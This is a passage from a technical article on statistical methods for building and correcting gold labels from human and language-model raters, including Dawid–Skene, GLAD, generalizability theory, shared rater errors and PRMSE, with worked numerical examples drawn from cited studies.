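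3. Use Bayes' rule, with these new values, to recalculate the probability of each class for every item. This is the E-step.
4. Return to step 2, but count each item fractionally. An item that is 80% likely to be correct counts as 0.8 of a correct item and 0.2 of an incorrect one.
5. Stop when another round barely improves the likelihood.

Suppose the three raters above label a very large dataset, and their votes occur exactly as often as their accuracies predict. Measured against the majority vote, the first rater has an accuracy of 0.82 and the others 0.76, because the strong rater is counted as wrong whenever the two weak ones agree on a different answer. The first E-step therefore gives a probability of only 0.31 that an answer with the votes yes, no and no is correct. The next four rounds give 0.41, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.50, and the sixth passes one half. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow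 but sure", and in this example it takes hundreds more rounds for the probability to settle near 0.80. An analyst who stopped after five rounds would still have the majority's label.

Small datasets are also a problem because EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin and colleagues note. Suppose a rater has seen five good outputs and passed all of them. The estimated probability that this rater fails good work is then 0, so a single fail from them would rule out "good" however everyone else voted. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this with a prior, which works roughly like adding eight imaginary ratings with 60% accuracy to each row of the rater's matrix. This rater's estimate becomes about 0.25, and it would fall to about 0.06 after 50 good outputs without a fail. A hierarchical version by Paun and colleagues instead pulls each rater's matrix toward that of a typical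 rater, which helps most for raters with few ratings. Pullin and colleagues report that this version generally predicts better than the original model.

### How many raters the model needs

Two raters and two classes give four possible patterns of votes, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each rater), so infinitely many solutions fit equally well. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture*, a study of infected foot wounds, illustrates this problem. With two laboratory tests, its estimates changed with the starting values, and the analysis then relied on a version with a third test.

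Three raters supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. This is just enough to estimate the model but leaves none to check it, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumptions hold. Four raters supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which leaves six for checking the model.

An analyst with only two raters can still estimate their error rates by making extra assumptions. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes an example using verdicts from both the judge and the jury in 411 American trials for burglary or car theft. Gastwirth and Sinclair assumed that the share of guilty defendants differed between the two crimes but that the error rates did not. This gave them six observed proportions from which to estimate six unknowns. They estimated the rate at which judges would convict an innocent defendant as 0.000, but the standard error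 was 0.399, making the estimate too imprecise to be of much use.

Even with many raters, two solutions remain. If we swap the labels "correct" and "incorrect" on every answer and turn each rater with an accuracy of 0.9 into one with an accuracy of 0.1, the predicted votes stay the same. Starting EM from the majority vote normally leads to the solution in which most raters are better than chance. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, exclude the other solution by requiring the two error rates to add up to less than 1, which means that a rater accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

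Either method picks the wrong solution if the raters are worse than chance. Zhang and Martinez asked seven language models to check answers to reasoning questions, in some cases without a reference answer. On the hard questions without a reference answer, all seven accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The fitted latent class models then ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

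### Difficult items and hidden ideal ratings

Dawid and Skene give each rater the same error rates on every item of a class, although some items are harder than others. GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, drops the confusion matrix and uses one number for each rater and one for each item:

log(P / (1 − P)) = rater ability × item easiness

P is the probability that the rater labels the item correctly. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, but only 55% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. Votes on hard items therefore count for less. Easiness cannot be negative, so a competent rater does no worse than guessing, even on the hardest possible item. The model therefore cannot represent an item that misleads competent raters, such as the padded essay in the earlier example that everyone scored too high.

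The *hierarchical rater model* addresses a weakness in many-facet Rasch measurement. If ten raters score the same essay, a Rasch model that links the student's ability directly to each rating treats the scores as ten separate pieces of evidence about the student, even though a lucky topic would raise all ten. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, insert a hidden step between the student and the ratings. The student's ability determines the probability of each *ideal rating* for an answer, the score that an unbiased, perfectly reliable rater would give. The ideal rating then determines the probability of each actual rating through a matrix for each rater, much as in Dawid and Skene's model.

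Patz and colleagues suggest simplifying the matrix by giving each row a single peak. The peak's position shows how severe the rater is. For example, a severe rater's most likely score for an answer with an ideal rating of 4 might be 3. Its width shows how unreliable the rater is. Two numbers per rater can then replace the 20 that a full matrix needs on a five-point scale.

The hidden step limits how much certainty extra raters can add. Suppose a student writes two essays. The ideal ratings vary around the student's ability, and the actual ratings vary around each ideal rating, each with a variance of 1. If ten raters score each essay, the student's mean score has an error variance of 1/2 + 1/20 = 0.55, or a standard error of 0.74. Treating all 20 ratings as independent would give 2/20 = 0.10, or a standard error of 0.32. As the number of raters grows, the first standard error approaches 0.71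 and the second approaches zero. Patz and colleagues cite simulations in which the Rasch model's standard errors were already much too small with two raters per answer.

A gold label describes one output, so the quantity to estimate is the ideal rating. The student's ability corresponds to the overall quality of the AI system that wrote the output. A developer who uses the same ratings to compare systems needs more outputs from each system, and adding raters per output is no substitute. Patz and colleagues also describe the estimated ideal rating as a kind of consensus among the raters who scored the answer. It is therefore close to the score an average rater would give and, despite its name, may differ from the score the answer deserves.

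### What classes lose when quality is continuous

The classes these models assume may not exist. An answer to an arithmetic problem is either correct or incorrect, but an essay that deserves a 4 may be almost a 5 or barely a 4. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, calculated what Dawid and Skene's model loses when quality varies continuously, as it does with essays. The study combines scores from several language models, but the same mathematics applies to human raters.

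Ahn's alternative model is also called AGORA. Like Uto and Ueno's generalized Rasch model, it treats quality as a continuous latent variable and gives each rater personal thresholds and a reliability value. It also uses correlations between criteria, so a summary's coherence scores help estimate its relevance. Ahn measures accuracy as the squared correlation between estimated and true quality. The ceiling is the accuracy of an analyst who knows every rater's parameters exactly.

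AGORA approaches this ceiling as the number of items grows, but Dawid–Skene stays below it however many items are rated. On a simulated five-point scale, this permanent loss is 0.002 to 0.004 with five raters, 0.011 to 0.017 with ten, and 0.050 to 0.055 with forty. The loss grows with the panel because ratings from a large panel can distinguish a strong 4 from a weak 4, but Dawid–Skene has only five classes. It is negligible for the three to five people who usually produce a gold label.

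The number of parameters matters more. Ahn also simulated items that really do fall into five classes, so that the assumptions of both approaches held. Dawid–Skene still needed about twelve times as many items as a version of AGORA for classes to reach the same accuracy, because it ignores the order of the scores and estimates 20 probabilities per rater, while the AGORA version estimates five. With three classes, it needed about 3.6 times as many items. With two there was no difference, so this objection does not apply to correct-or-incorrect labels.

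Ahn then tested the methods on summaries (SummEval), chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22), using 100 random panels of five language models. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human ratings.

| Method | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all 1,600 | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all 360 | WMT22, 50 items | WMT22, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
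| Plain average | .518 | .543 | .715 | .703 | .441 | .434 |
| Dawid–Skene | .514 | .561 | .702 | .717 | .420 | .438 |
| GLAD | .510 | .537 | .718 | .712 | .445 | .437 |
| AGORA | .545 | .568 | .728 | .729 | .450 | .439 |

With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average on all three benchmarks. With all the items, it did better than the average on all three and almost matched AGORA on the translations. GLAD, which describes each rater with a single number, beat Dawid–Skene on two of the small samples but on none of the full datasets. For a small set of ordinal ratings, a model that uses the order of the scores, or simply the mean, is therefore a better choice than Dawid–Skene. None of the gaps is large, though, and the methods were scored against human ratings, so an error that the language models share with the human raters would count as accuracy.

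### Raters who make the same mistakes

All of these models estimate each rater's accuracy from the agreement among raters. If two raters agree for some reason other than the truth, the model still counts their agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

The effect is easy to calculate for three raters when half of the items belong to each class and each rater is equally accurate on both. Define a rater's *margin* as twice the accuracy minus 1, so that an accuracy of 0.9 gives a margin of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.2. Define the *net agreement* of two raters as the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Under conditional independence, it equals the product of their margins. Rater 1's margin then follows from quantities that the analyst can observe:

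margin₁² = agreement₁₂ × agreement₁₃ / agreement₂₃

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the net agreements are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so Rater 1's margin is 0.8, which is correct.

Now suppose that Rater 3 copies Rater 2's label on half of the items and labels the rest independently. All three raters are exactly as accurate as before, and Rater 1 agrees with the others as often as before, but the net agreement between Raters 2 and 3 rises from 0.04 to 0.52. The formula now gives a margin of 0.22 for Rater 1 and 0.72 for each of the others. The estimated accuracies are therefore 61% for Rater 1, the expert, and 86% for Raters 2 and 3. If Rater 1 votes yes and the others vote no, the model's probability for yes is 4%, whereas an analyst who knew about the copying would calculate 84%. With complete copying, the model would estimate that Raters 2 and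 3 are 100% accurate, and in both cases it fits the votes perfectly.

Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derive the general formulas for three medical tests without assuming equal classes or symmetric errors. They conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

Raters can make the same errors without copying each other. Medical tests may all react to the same substance in the blood, or may all miss mild cases, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains. Human raters may have learned from the same training examples, or may all be misled by a confident tone. Differences in item difficulty have a similar effect, because errors cluster on the hard items.

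Some studies have compared the model's estimates of error rates with the true rates. Spencer reports data from Pepe and Janes on three hearing tests given to 666 people whose hearing was also measured by a reliable standard. The latent class model estimated that the first test wrongly flagged 12.9% of people with normal hearing and missed 15.9% of those with hearing loss. The actual rates were 40.1% and 33.6%. The model also underestimated both error rates for the other two tests.

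In another of Spencer's examples, Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about bad grades, then checked the answers against the university's records. The model estimated that 2.1% of those with a D or an F denied it on the first question, but the records showed that 26.2% had. A graduate who hides or forgets a bad grade once will probably do it again, and the model treats consistent answers as true.

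Spencer builds on a proof by Uebersax that explains why the errors usually go in this direction. Under fairly general conditions, the hidden class in the model is the division of items that minimizes the raters' error rates, so any real division that differs from it must have larger error rates. Even if a corrected label looks very reliable, the raters may be much less accurate than estimated.

### Testing for shared errors

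With four or more raters, the data contain more information than the basic model needs, so an analyst can check conditional independence by adding terms for correlated errors and seeing whether the fit improves. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a gene variant, did this and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. Independence is plausible there because different laboratory methods are likely to fail for different reasons.

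A poor fit is harder to interpret. Let Raters 1, 2 and 3 be as before, with Rater 3 copying half of Rater 2's labels, and add an independent Rater 4 with an accuracy of 80%. The votes now clearly violate conditional independence, but at least two explanations account for them:

| Explanation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 2 and 3 share errors | 90% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
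| Raters 1 and 4 share errors | 61% | 86% | 86% | 58% |

Both rows predict exactly the same frequency for each of the 16 possible patterns of votes, so more items would not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst has to know something else, for instance that Raters 2 and 3 sat next to each other.

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that when a model allows for dependence between medical tests, assuming the wrong kind of dependence can bias the estimates of both error rates and prevalence. With a small number of tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of research on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. In rating projects, raters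 take the place of tests, and few projects have more than ten raters per item.

In follow-up work, according to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that if the true condition is known for even a small percentage of cases, the estimated error rates no longer depend much on the assumed form of dependence. For human ratings, this would mean establishing the true label for some items by a method more trustworthy than the panel.

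### Asking the same model ten times

Language models provide an extreme case of shared errors. Their answers vary from one run to the next, so developers often ask a model to label the same item several times and combine the results as if several raters had voted. Zhang and Martinez tested this with 52,500 judgments by their seven models, which labelled each item ten times under three different prompts. On the easier of their two sets of questions, the correlation between repeated labels of the same item, among items of the same true class, was between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent ratings that N correlated ones are worth is

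N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Ten ratings with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2, independent ratings. Across the models and prompts, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. On these questions, even an unlimited number of repetitions would have been worth less than two.

A latent class model that assumes independence treats repeated identical judgments as evidence of accuracy. If a judge accepts a wrong answer ten times out of ten, the most likely explanation under independence is that the answer is right. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, the sum of the fitted error rates was too low, typically by 0.31. The 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never included the true value.

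Zhang and Martinez propose a version with one extra parameter for the correlation, which needs at least five ratings per item instead of three. On the easier questions, its intervals included the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in 90% of settings, but they were about twelve times as wide. The correction weakens as the correlation rises. In simulations with a true total error rate of 0.25 and ten ratings per item, the new model was almost unbiased at a correlation of 0.25. At a correlation of 0.90, it underestimated the error rate by 0.19, nearly as much as the model that assumes independence. When all ten labels are almost always identical, the data cannot show whether the model is accurate or merely consistent.

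When Zhang and Martinez supplied the true class for 10% of the items, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 0.12 to 0.03 in the settings where the models were better than chance. The ranking of individual items did not improve. A few trusted labels can therefore correct a dataset's overall pass rate but leave many of its gold labels wrong.

Using different language models reduces the problem but does not remove it, since they may have learned from similar data. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use the term "correlation collapse" for panels that look confident because their members share a bias. One of their tests used 17 language models and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. The majority vote was wrong on 23% of the items. In the half of the items on which Dawid–Skene was most certain, the error rate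 was still 9%. On LLMEval², a smaller benchmark with five models, the error rate was 21% overall and 20% in the more certain half, so Dawid–Skene's certainty barely helped identify the correct labels.

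## Generalizability theory: how much of the score comes from the rater

Unlike Rasch and latent class models, which describe individual raters, generalizability theory describes the pool they come from. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, so a developer can use it to predict how reliable the gold labels would be with more or fewer raters per output.

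### Dividing the variance

A *G-study*, short for generalizability study, makes this division. In the simplest design, every rater scores every output once, and each rating is a sum:

rating = overall mean + output effect + rater effect + residual

The output effect is the output's average-rater score, which the theory calls its *universe score*, minus the overall mean. The rater effect is the rater's severity or leniency. The residual combines momentary error with the rater's reaction to this output, such as a fondness for its topic. The variance of each term is a *variance component*.

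*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for linguists, gives an example in which three human raters score 120 written requests from 0 to 5 for appropriateness. In each request, a learner of English asks a professor for more time. Kishore simulated the ratings from chosen variances, so the numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence about real raters. The G-study gives a variance of 0.871 for the requests (62% of the total), 0.145 for rater severity (10%) and 0.391 for the residual (28%). The square root of 0.145 is 0.38, so a typical rater is about 0.4 points harsher or more lenient than the average.

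The calculation starts from each response's average rating. When the same raters score every response, their severity shifts all the averages equally and so doesn't change their variance. With three raters, the residual adds a third of its own variance, or 0.13, to the variance of the averages. Kishore's figures imply that the averages had a variance of about 1.00, and subtracting 0.13 leaves 0.87 for differences between the responses. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), derives the general formulas.

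The number of raters limits how precisely a study can estimate the rater variance. Kishore also simulated ratings by three language models and estimated the variance of their severity at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A real study with three human raters would have much the same problem, and having them rate more responses would hardly help.

### Predicting reliability for other numbers of raters

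A *D-study*, or decision study, uses the variance components to predict the reliability of an average over n raters. There are two coefficients, both between 0 and 1. The *relative* or *generalizability coefficient* is

output variance / (output variance + residual variance / n)

and the *absolute* or *dependability coefficient* is

output variance / (output variance + (rater variance + residual variance) / n)

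Kishore's variances give a relative coefficient of 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69 for one rater. Kishore reports this value and the value for three raters, 0.87. The other values in the table are calculated from the same variances.

| Raters per response | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient | Typical error in the score level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
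| 3 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

The relative coefficient is appropriate when only the order of the outputs matters and the same raters scored all of them. It is the expected squared correlation between the labels and the average-rater scores, so analysts use it to correct agreement statistics for unreliable labels. The absolute coefficient is appropriate when the level of the score matters, such as when a developer applies a pass mark or checks whether a judge is too lenient.

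The absolute coefficient also applies to rankings when different outputs have different raters, since an output can then rank low because its raters were harsh. NCME shows that relative and absolute error become identical if each output has its own raters. Many AI datasets come close to this, because each output goes to whichever workers are available. A developer might run a pilot in which three people rate every output, report a coefficient of 0.87, and then divide the real work among a large crowd. With Kishore's variances, the reliability of those labels would be 0.83.

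A severity correction doesn't remove the residual, so even a perfect one could raise the absolute coefficient only to the level of the relative one. For a single rater, that would be from 0.62 to 0.69. Adding two more raters would raise the absolute coefficient to 0.83 without any correction. Correction helps more in a pool where severity varies more and the residual is smaller.

To find how many raters to buy, the developer can turn the formula around:

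n = target / (1 − target) × error variance / output variance

For an absolute coefficient of 0.80, this gives 4 × 0.536 / 0.871 = 2.5, so three raters are enough. A target of 0.90 requires six.

The same planning works for panels of language models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which three models judged 141 chatbot responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating every judgement eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

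### From the pool to a single label

None of this corrects any particular label. A rater variance of 0.145 means that some raters are harsher than others, but it does not identify them or the outputs they scored. That takes individual severity estimates, such as those from a Rasch model. The variance components do, however, supply a general adjustment called *shrinkage*, which moves every score toward the mean:

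shrunken score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × overall mean

Suppose the overall mean is 2.5 and an output has an observed score of 4.5. An unusually high score probably includes some luck, so the best estimate of the output's true score is lower. With a single rater and a reliability of 0.69, the shrunken score is 3.9. With three raters and a reliability of 0.87, it is 4.2. If all outputs have the same single rater, shrinkage reduces the typical error in their relative scores from 0.63 to 0.52 points. With three raters, it reduces the error only from 0.36 to 0.34.

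Brennan (2012) warns in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that the smaller error has "a substantial price". Shrunken scores are biased, tending to be too low for excellent work and too high for poor work. If all scores shrink by the same proportion toward one mean, their order and a judge's correlation with them stay the same, but measures such as the average size of the judge's errors change.

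Shrinkage can change the order of the outputs if some have more raters than others. With the absolute coefficients in the table, a single rating of 4.6 shrinks to 3.8, and an average of 4.4 from three raters shrinks to 4.1. The second output now ranks higher, which is reasonable because its score rests on more ratings.

Shrinking each group of outputs toward its own mean is harder to defend. Suppose two AI systems' outputs average 3.5 and 2.0, and each system has an output with a single rating of 4.0. If the reliability is 0.69 for both, the stronger system's output gets a label of 3.8 and the weaker system's gets 3.4. These estimates may be more accurate on average, but identical ratings now produce different labels depending on which system wrote the output. Brennan points out that a person has as many shrunken scores as groups they belong to. A judge that isn't told which system wrote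 an output would then agree less with the labels because it scores equal work equally.

Variance components can also help adjust scores for individual raters. Longford (1994), in *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment*, extended a model based on generalizability theory to estimate individual essay scores with the smallest possible average squared error. Longford (1996), in *Adjustment for Reader Rating Behavior in the Test of Written English*, evaluated an adjustment for differences between readers on real examination data. The adjustment reduced the error for all essays except those graded by readers with small workloads. This result depends on the assumption that reader assignment was unrelated to essay quality.

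Correcting for severity can add error when a rater has scored only a few outputs, because chance differences between small batches can look like severity, as with unlinked raters in a Rasch model. Suppose each output has one randomly assigned rater, and an analyst subtracts from each score the difference between that rater's average and the overall average. Under Kishore's variances, this adjustment increases the average squared error for raters with three outputs or fewer and reduces it for raters with four or more. If severity varied only half as widely, a rater would need at least 14 outputs for the adjustment to reduce the error.

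### Raters as a fixed panel or as a sample

Before calculating a coefficient, the analyst has to decide whether to treat the raters as *random* or *fixed*. If they are random, they are a sample from a larger pool, and the label estimates the average score that pool would give. One rater's particular preference for an output then counts as error. If the raters are fixed, the panel itself is the standard, and the label should reflect its members' preferences.

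Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, show that treating the raters as fixed moves the interaction between work and rater from the error into the universe-score variance, so both coefficients rise. The analyst must be able to separate this interaction from momentary error. That is impossible in Kishore's human data, where each rater scored each response once, but possible for the simulated language models, which scored each response five times with each of four prompts. For an average over three models and four prompts, the relative coefficient is 0.93 if the models are treated as a sample and 0.98 if they are treated as fixed.

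The labels are the same in both cases, but the higher figure supports a narrower claim. Crowd workers are best treated as a sample, because the next project will use different people. It makes sense to treat a small expert committee as fixed if its decisions define the standard and the same committee will make future decisions. Messing treats language-model judges as fixed because developers choose them deliberately and usually do not want to generalise to other models.

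Repeated runs of one model are an extreme case of fixing the rater facet. In Kishore's simulation, five runs of the same model and prompt agreed almost perfectly, with Krippendorff's alpha between .91 and .94. But the relative coefficient for a single run was only .74 when other models and prompts would have been equally acceptable. Sunkavalli found a similar contrast on real essays. Each judge needed at most two runs to reach a self-consistency of .80, but on three of the four English essay sets the judges were still less accurate than a second trained human. In the Brazilian essay scores, differences in severity between the twelve judges accounted for 16.7% of the total variance.

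Neither choice exposes an error that all the raters share. Lee and Harris classify systematic rater bias as a threat to validity that rarely enters the calculation of reliability. A shared preference can even raise the coefficient, because it adds consistent differences between the outputs' scores. When Kishore built a preference for long responses into all three models, their response variance was 1.089, compared with 0.871 for the human raters. The models passed the usual tests of reliability and agreement. Kishore detected the bias only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. It grew by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length.

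### Human and model raters on the AP Chinese exam

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied the theory to real ratings. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two email replies in Chinese for an experimental version of the AP Chinese exam, which high school students take for college credit. Two trained human raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the relative coefficient was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the models.

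The human raters differed more in severity than the models did. Their rater variance was 0.091 for stories and 0.096 for emails, against 0.036 and 0.000 for the models. The models were less reliable because they disagreed about which students were better, and this disagreement varied from task to task. The residual, which contains this effect, was 0.311 and 0.396 for the models, against 0.068 and 0.088 for the humans. Some models were also harsher on one task than on another. Correcting each model with a single severity value would therefore have removed little of the disagreement.

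The study also shows how much a coefficient depends on what the developer wants to measure. Ordinary inter-rater reliability compares scores on the same task. Measured this way, a single human rater had a reliability of .75 for stories and .85 for emails. When a student's score had to generalise to other tasks, these values fell to .57 and .54, because students who did well on one task often did less well on another. For the models, the values fell from .54 and .65 to .39 and .29. In AI evaluation, the higher figures correspond to labels for individual outputs, and the lower ones to conclusions about the system that wrote them.

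A panel of one human and two models was more reliable than a panel of three models. For emails, however, one human and one model did better than one human and two models, because a plain average gave the two models two-thirds of the weight. The simple D-study formula predicts that every extra rater helps, but it assumes all raters come from the same pool.

These estimates are rough because they come from only two human raters and 30 students. The models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old, so the gap of 0.10 is poor evidence about current judges.

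### When the same raters label many items

A rater's severity does not average out over the outputs that the rater scores. If Kishore's three raters score all 120 responses, the standard error of the overall average from differences in severity alone is √(0.145 / 3) = 0.22 points. If 360 different people each gave one of the 360 ratings, that standard error would be 0.02 points. A judge whose scores average 0.2 points above those of the three raters may therefore be no more lenient than the rater pool as a whole. Having the same three people rate more responses would not reduce the 0.22-point standard error.

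Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the consequences for comparisons between AI models, using simulation rather than a G-study. They repeatedly drew items and raters from real datasets and simulated two models, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its ratings randomly changed. They then looked for the fewest ratings a statistical test needed to detect the worse model. One version of the simulation drew new raters for each item, and another tracked the same raters across items.

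The DICES dataset contains safety ratings of 350 conversations by 123 people, each of whom rated every conversation. When the researchers measured the average gap between the models' and the people's distributions of labels, keeping track of raters increased the best number of raters per conversation from 40 to 100, the largest tested. The total stayed at 1,000 ratings, so the best design had only ten conversations. On a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20 and the total from 500 to 1,000 ratings.

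The best number of raters per item did not rise for every measure. When the researchers compared majority votes, it stayed at 40 for the conversations and at one for the comments. But even with one rater per comment, the test needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Across all eight measures, the comment dataset required two to five times as many ratings once the simulation accounted for the same people labelling many comments.

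## Testing a judge against corrected labels

After studying the rater effects in a set of human ratings, a developer can replace each gold label with a corrected label and compare the judge with that, or keep the original labels and correct the agreement statistic for the error in them. If the labels are categories, such as correct and incorrect, the developer can also correct the judge's estimated error rates for the humans' mistakes.

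| What the developer corrects | What goes in | What comes out | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels | Ratings with the raters' identities and enough overlap between raters | A corrected label for each output, to compare with the judge's score | The small number of ratings per output |
| The agreement statistic | The judge's scores, and two ratings each for a random sample of outputs | The judge's estimated agreement with the average-rater score | The estimate of the raters' random error |
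| The judge's error rates | The judge's labels, human labels and the humans' error rates | How often the judge accepts right answers and wrong ones | The estimate of the humans' error rates |

Corrected labels are useful because they show which outputs the judge scored differently from the panel. Correction removes the effects of severity and similar rater habits but leaves random error, which is easy to handle badly. Suppose a Dawid–Skene model gives each of 100 answers an 80% probability of being correct, and 80 really are. A perfect judge accepts those 80 and rejects the other 20. If the developer labels all 100 correct, the judge's measured accuracy is 80%. If the developer instead draws each label at random according to its probability, to carry the uncertainty through to the result, the measured accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% on average.

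A better way to get an interval is to resample the outputs and the raters many times, refit the rater model each time and recompute the judge's agreement. The interval then also reflects uncertainty in the severity estimates. It will still be centred too low, because random error in the labels lowers the judge's measured agreement, so a developer often needs to correct the agreement statistic as well as the labels.

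### Keeping the judge out of the panel

Whatever the developer corrects, the judge's own scores must not be used to define the target. Suppose that two people's ratings correlate at 0.6, and that a judge gives random scores with the same spread as theirs. The judge's scores have zero correlation with the average of the two people's ratings, but including them in that average raises the correlation to 0.49.

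A rater model would probably give this judge little weight, since it agrees with no other rater. But several judges with similar errors can gain weight while the humans lose it, just as dependent human raters do in a Dawid–Skene model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models made such similar errors that they were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

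Including judges in the panel can also change the model's estimates for the human raters. Sunkavalli estimated halo for the human raters of two sets of English essays as the correlation that remained between their scores on different criteria after the Rasch model had accounted for essay quality. These correlations were between .00 and .26 when the model contained only humans, and between .36 and .59 when it also contained eleven judges. The human raters were the same in both analyses, so the judges had changed the baseline from which the model calculated halo.

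A joint model of humans and judges still suits some purposes, such as comparing the severity of several judges. Sunkavalli used one for this, but checked the results against plain averages and measured the judges' accuracy directly against human scores.

### Correcting the agreement statistic

*Proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE) adjusts a judge's result for the random error in the labels. It is the share of the variance in true scores that the judge's scores predict. A "true score" here means the average score raters would give an item, which may differ from the score it deserves.

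Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, derive the statistic by treating each human rating as the true score plus a random error. Let V be the variance of one rater's errors. Averaging two ratings halves it:

variance of two-rater means = variance of true scores + V / 2

If the human errors are unrelated to the judge's scores, the judge's average squared error splits in the same way:

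squared error against the means = squared error against the true scores + V / 2

The developer estimates V as half the average squared difference between the two ratings of an output, and then subtracts V / 2 from both quantities:

PRMSE = 1 − (squared error against the true scores / variance of true scores)

Suppose the two-rater means have a variance of 0.8, V is 0.4, and the judge's squared error against the means is 0.38. The same calculation without the subtraction gives R², the usual share of variance explained.

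| | Target: observed means | Target: true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the target | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Judge's squared error | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Share of variance predicted | R² = 0.525 | PRMSE = 0.70 |

The PRMSE depends heavily on the estimate of V. It would be 0.65 with an estimate of 0.3 and 0.76 with 0.5. An estimate of 0.8 would make the judge's squared error negative and the PRMSE 1.05, both of which are impossible.

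Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They simulated 200 raters in four groups, with average correlations between raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. One simulated scoring system predicted 80% of the variance in the true scores. Its R² against the mean of two raters' scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending only on which raters supplied the labels, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

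A common adjustment, which subtracts the system's correlation with humans from the correlation between two humans, did not solve the problem. For this one system, the difference ranged from −0.05 to −0.30. When the researchers tested 25 systems against different pairs of raters, the adjustment ranked some nearly perfect systems below mid-quality ones, whereas PRMSE ranked the quality levels correctly. PRMSE has this advantage only when the labels differ in quality, because it does not change the ranking of judges tested against the same labels.

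Estimating PRMSE precisely requires a large sample of outputs with two ratings each. In simulations with raters who correlated at 0.40, the PRMSE values spanned a range of 1.01 with 100 double-scored responses and 0.24 with 1,000. When the raters correlated at 0.80, the range with 1,000 responses was 0.06. Loukina and colleagues recommend double-scoring at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65.

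Recent studies of language models have used far fewer responses. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, had four models grade school tests from Massachusetts, with 110 to 310 responses for each model and subject. Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same QWK in mathematics (0.81) and science (0.82), but its PRMSE was lower in mathematics (0.73) than in science (0.84). This gap may have arisen because the human scores in science were noisier, which PRMSE would correct for, but with samples this small some of it may be chance.

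### What severity does to PRMSE

The raters in the simulation differed only in random error. Loukina and colleagues limited their study to rating processes that minimise rater bias and assumed that errors average zero and do not depend on the item. If many raters each score a different random set of outputs, their severity behaves much like random error, and PRMSE corrects for it.

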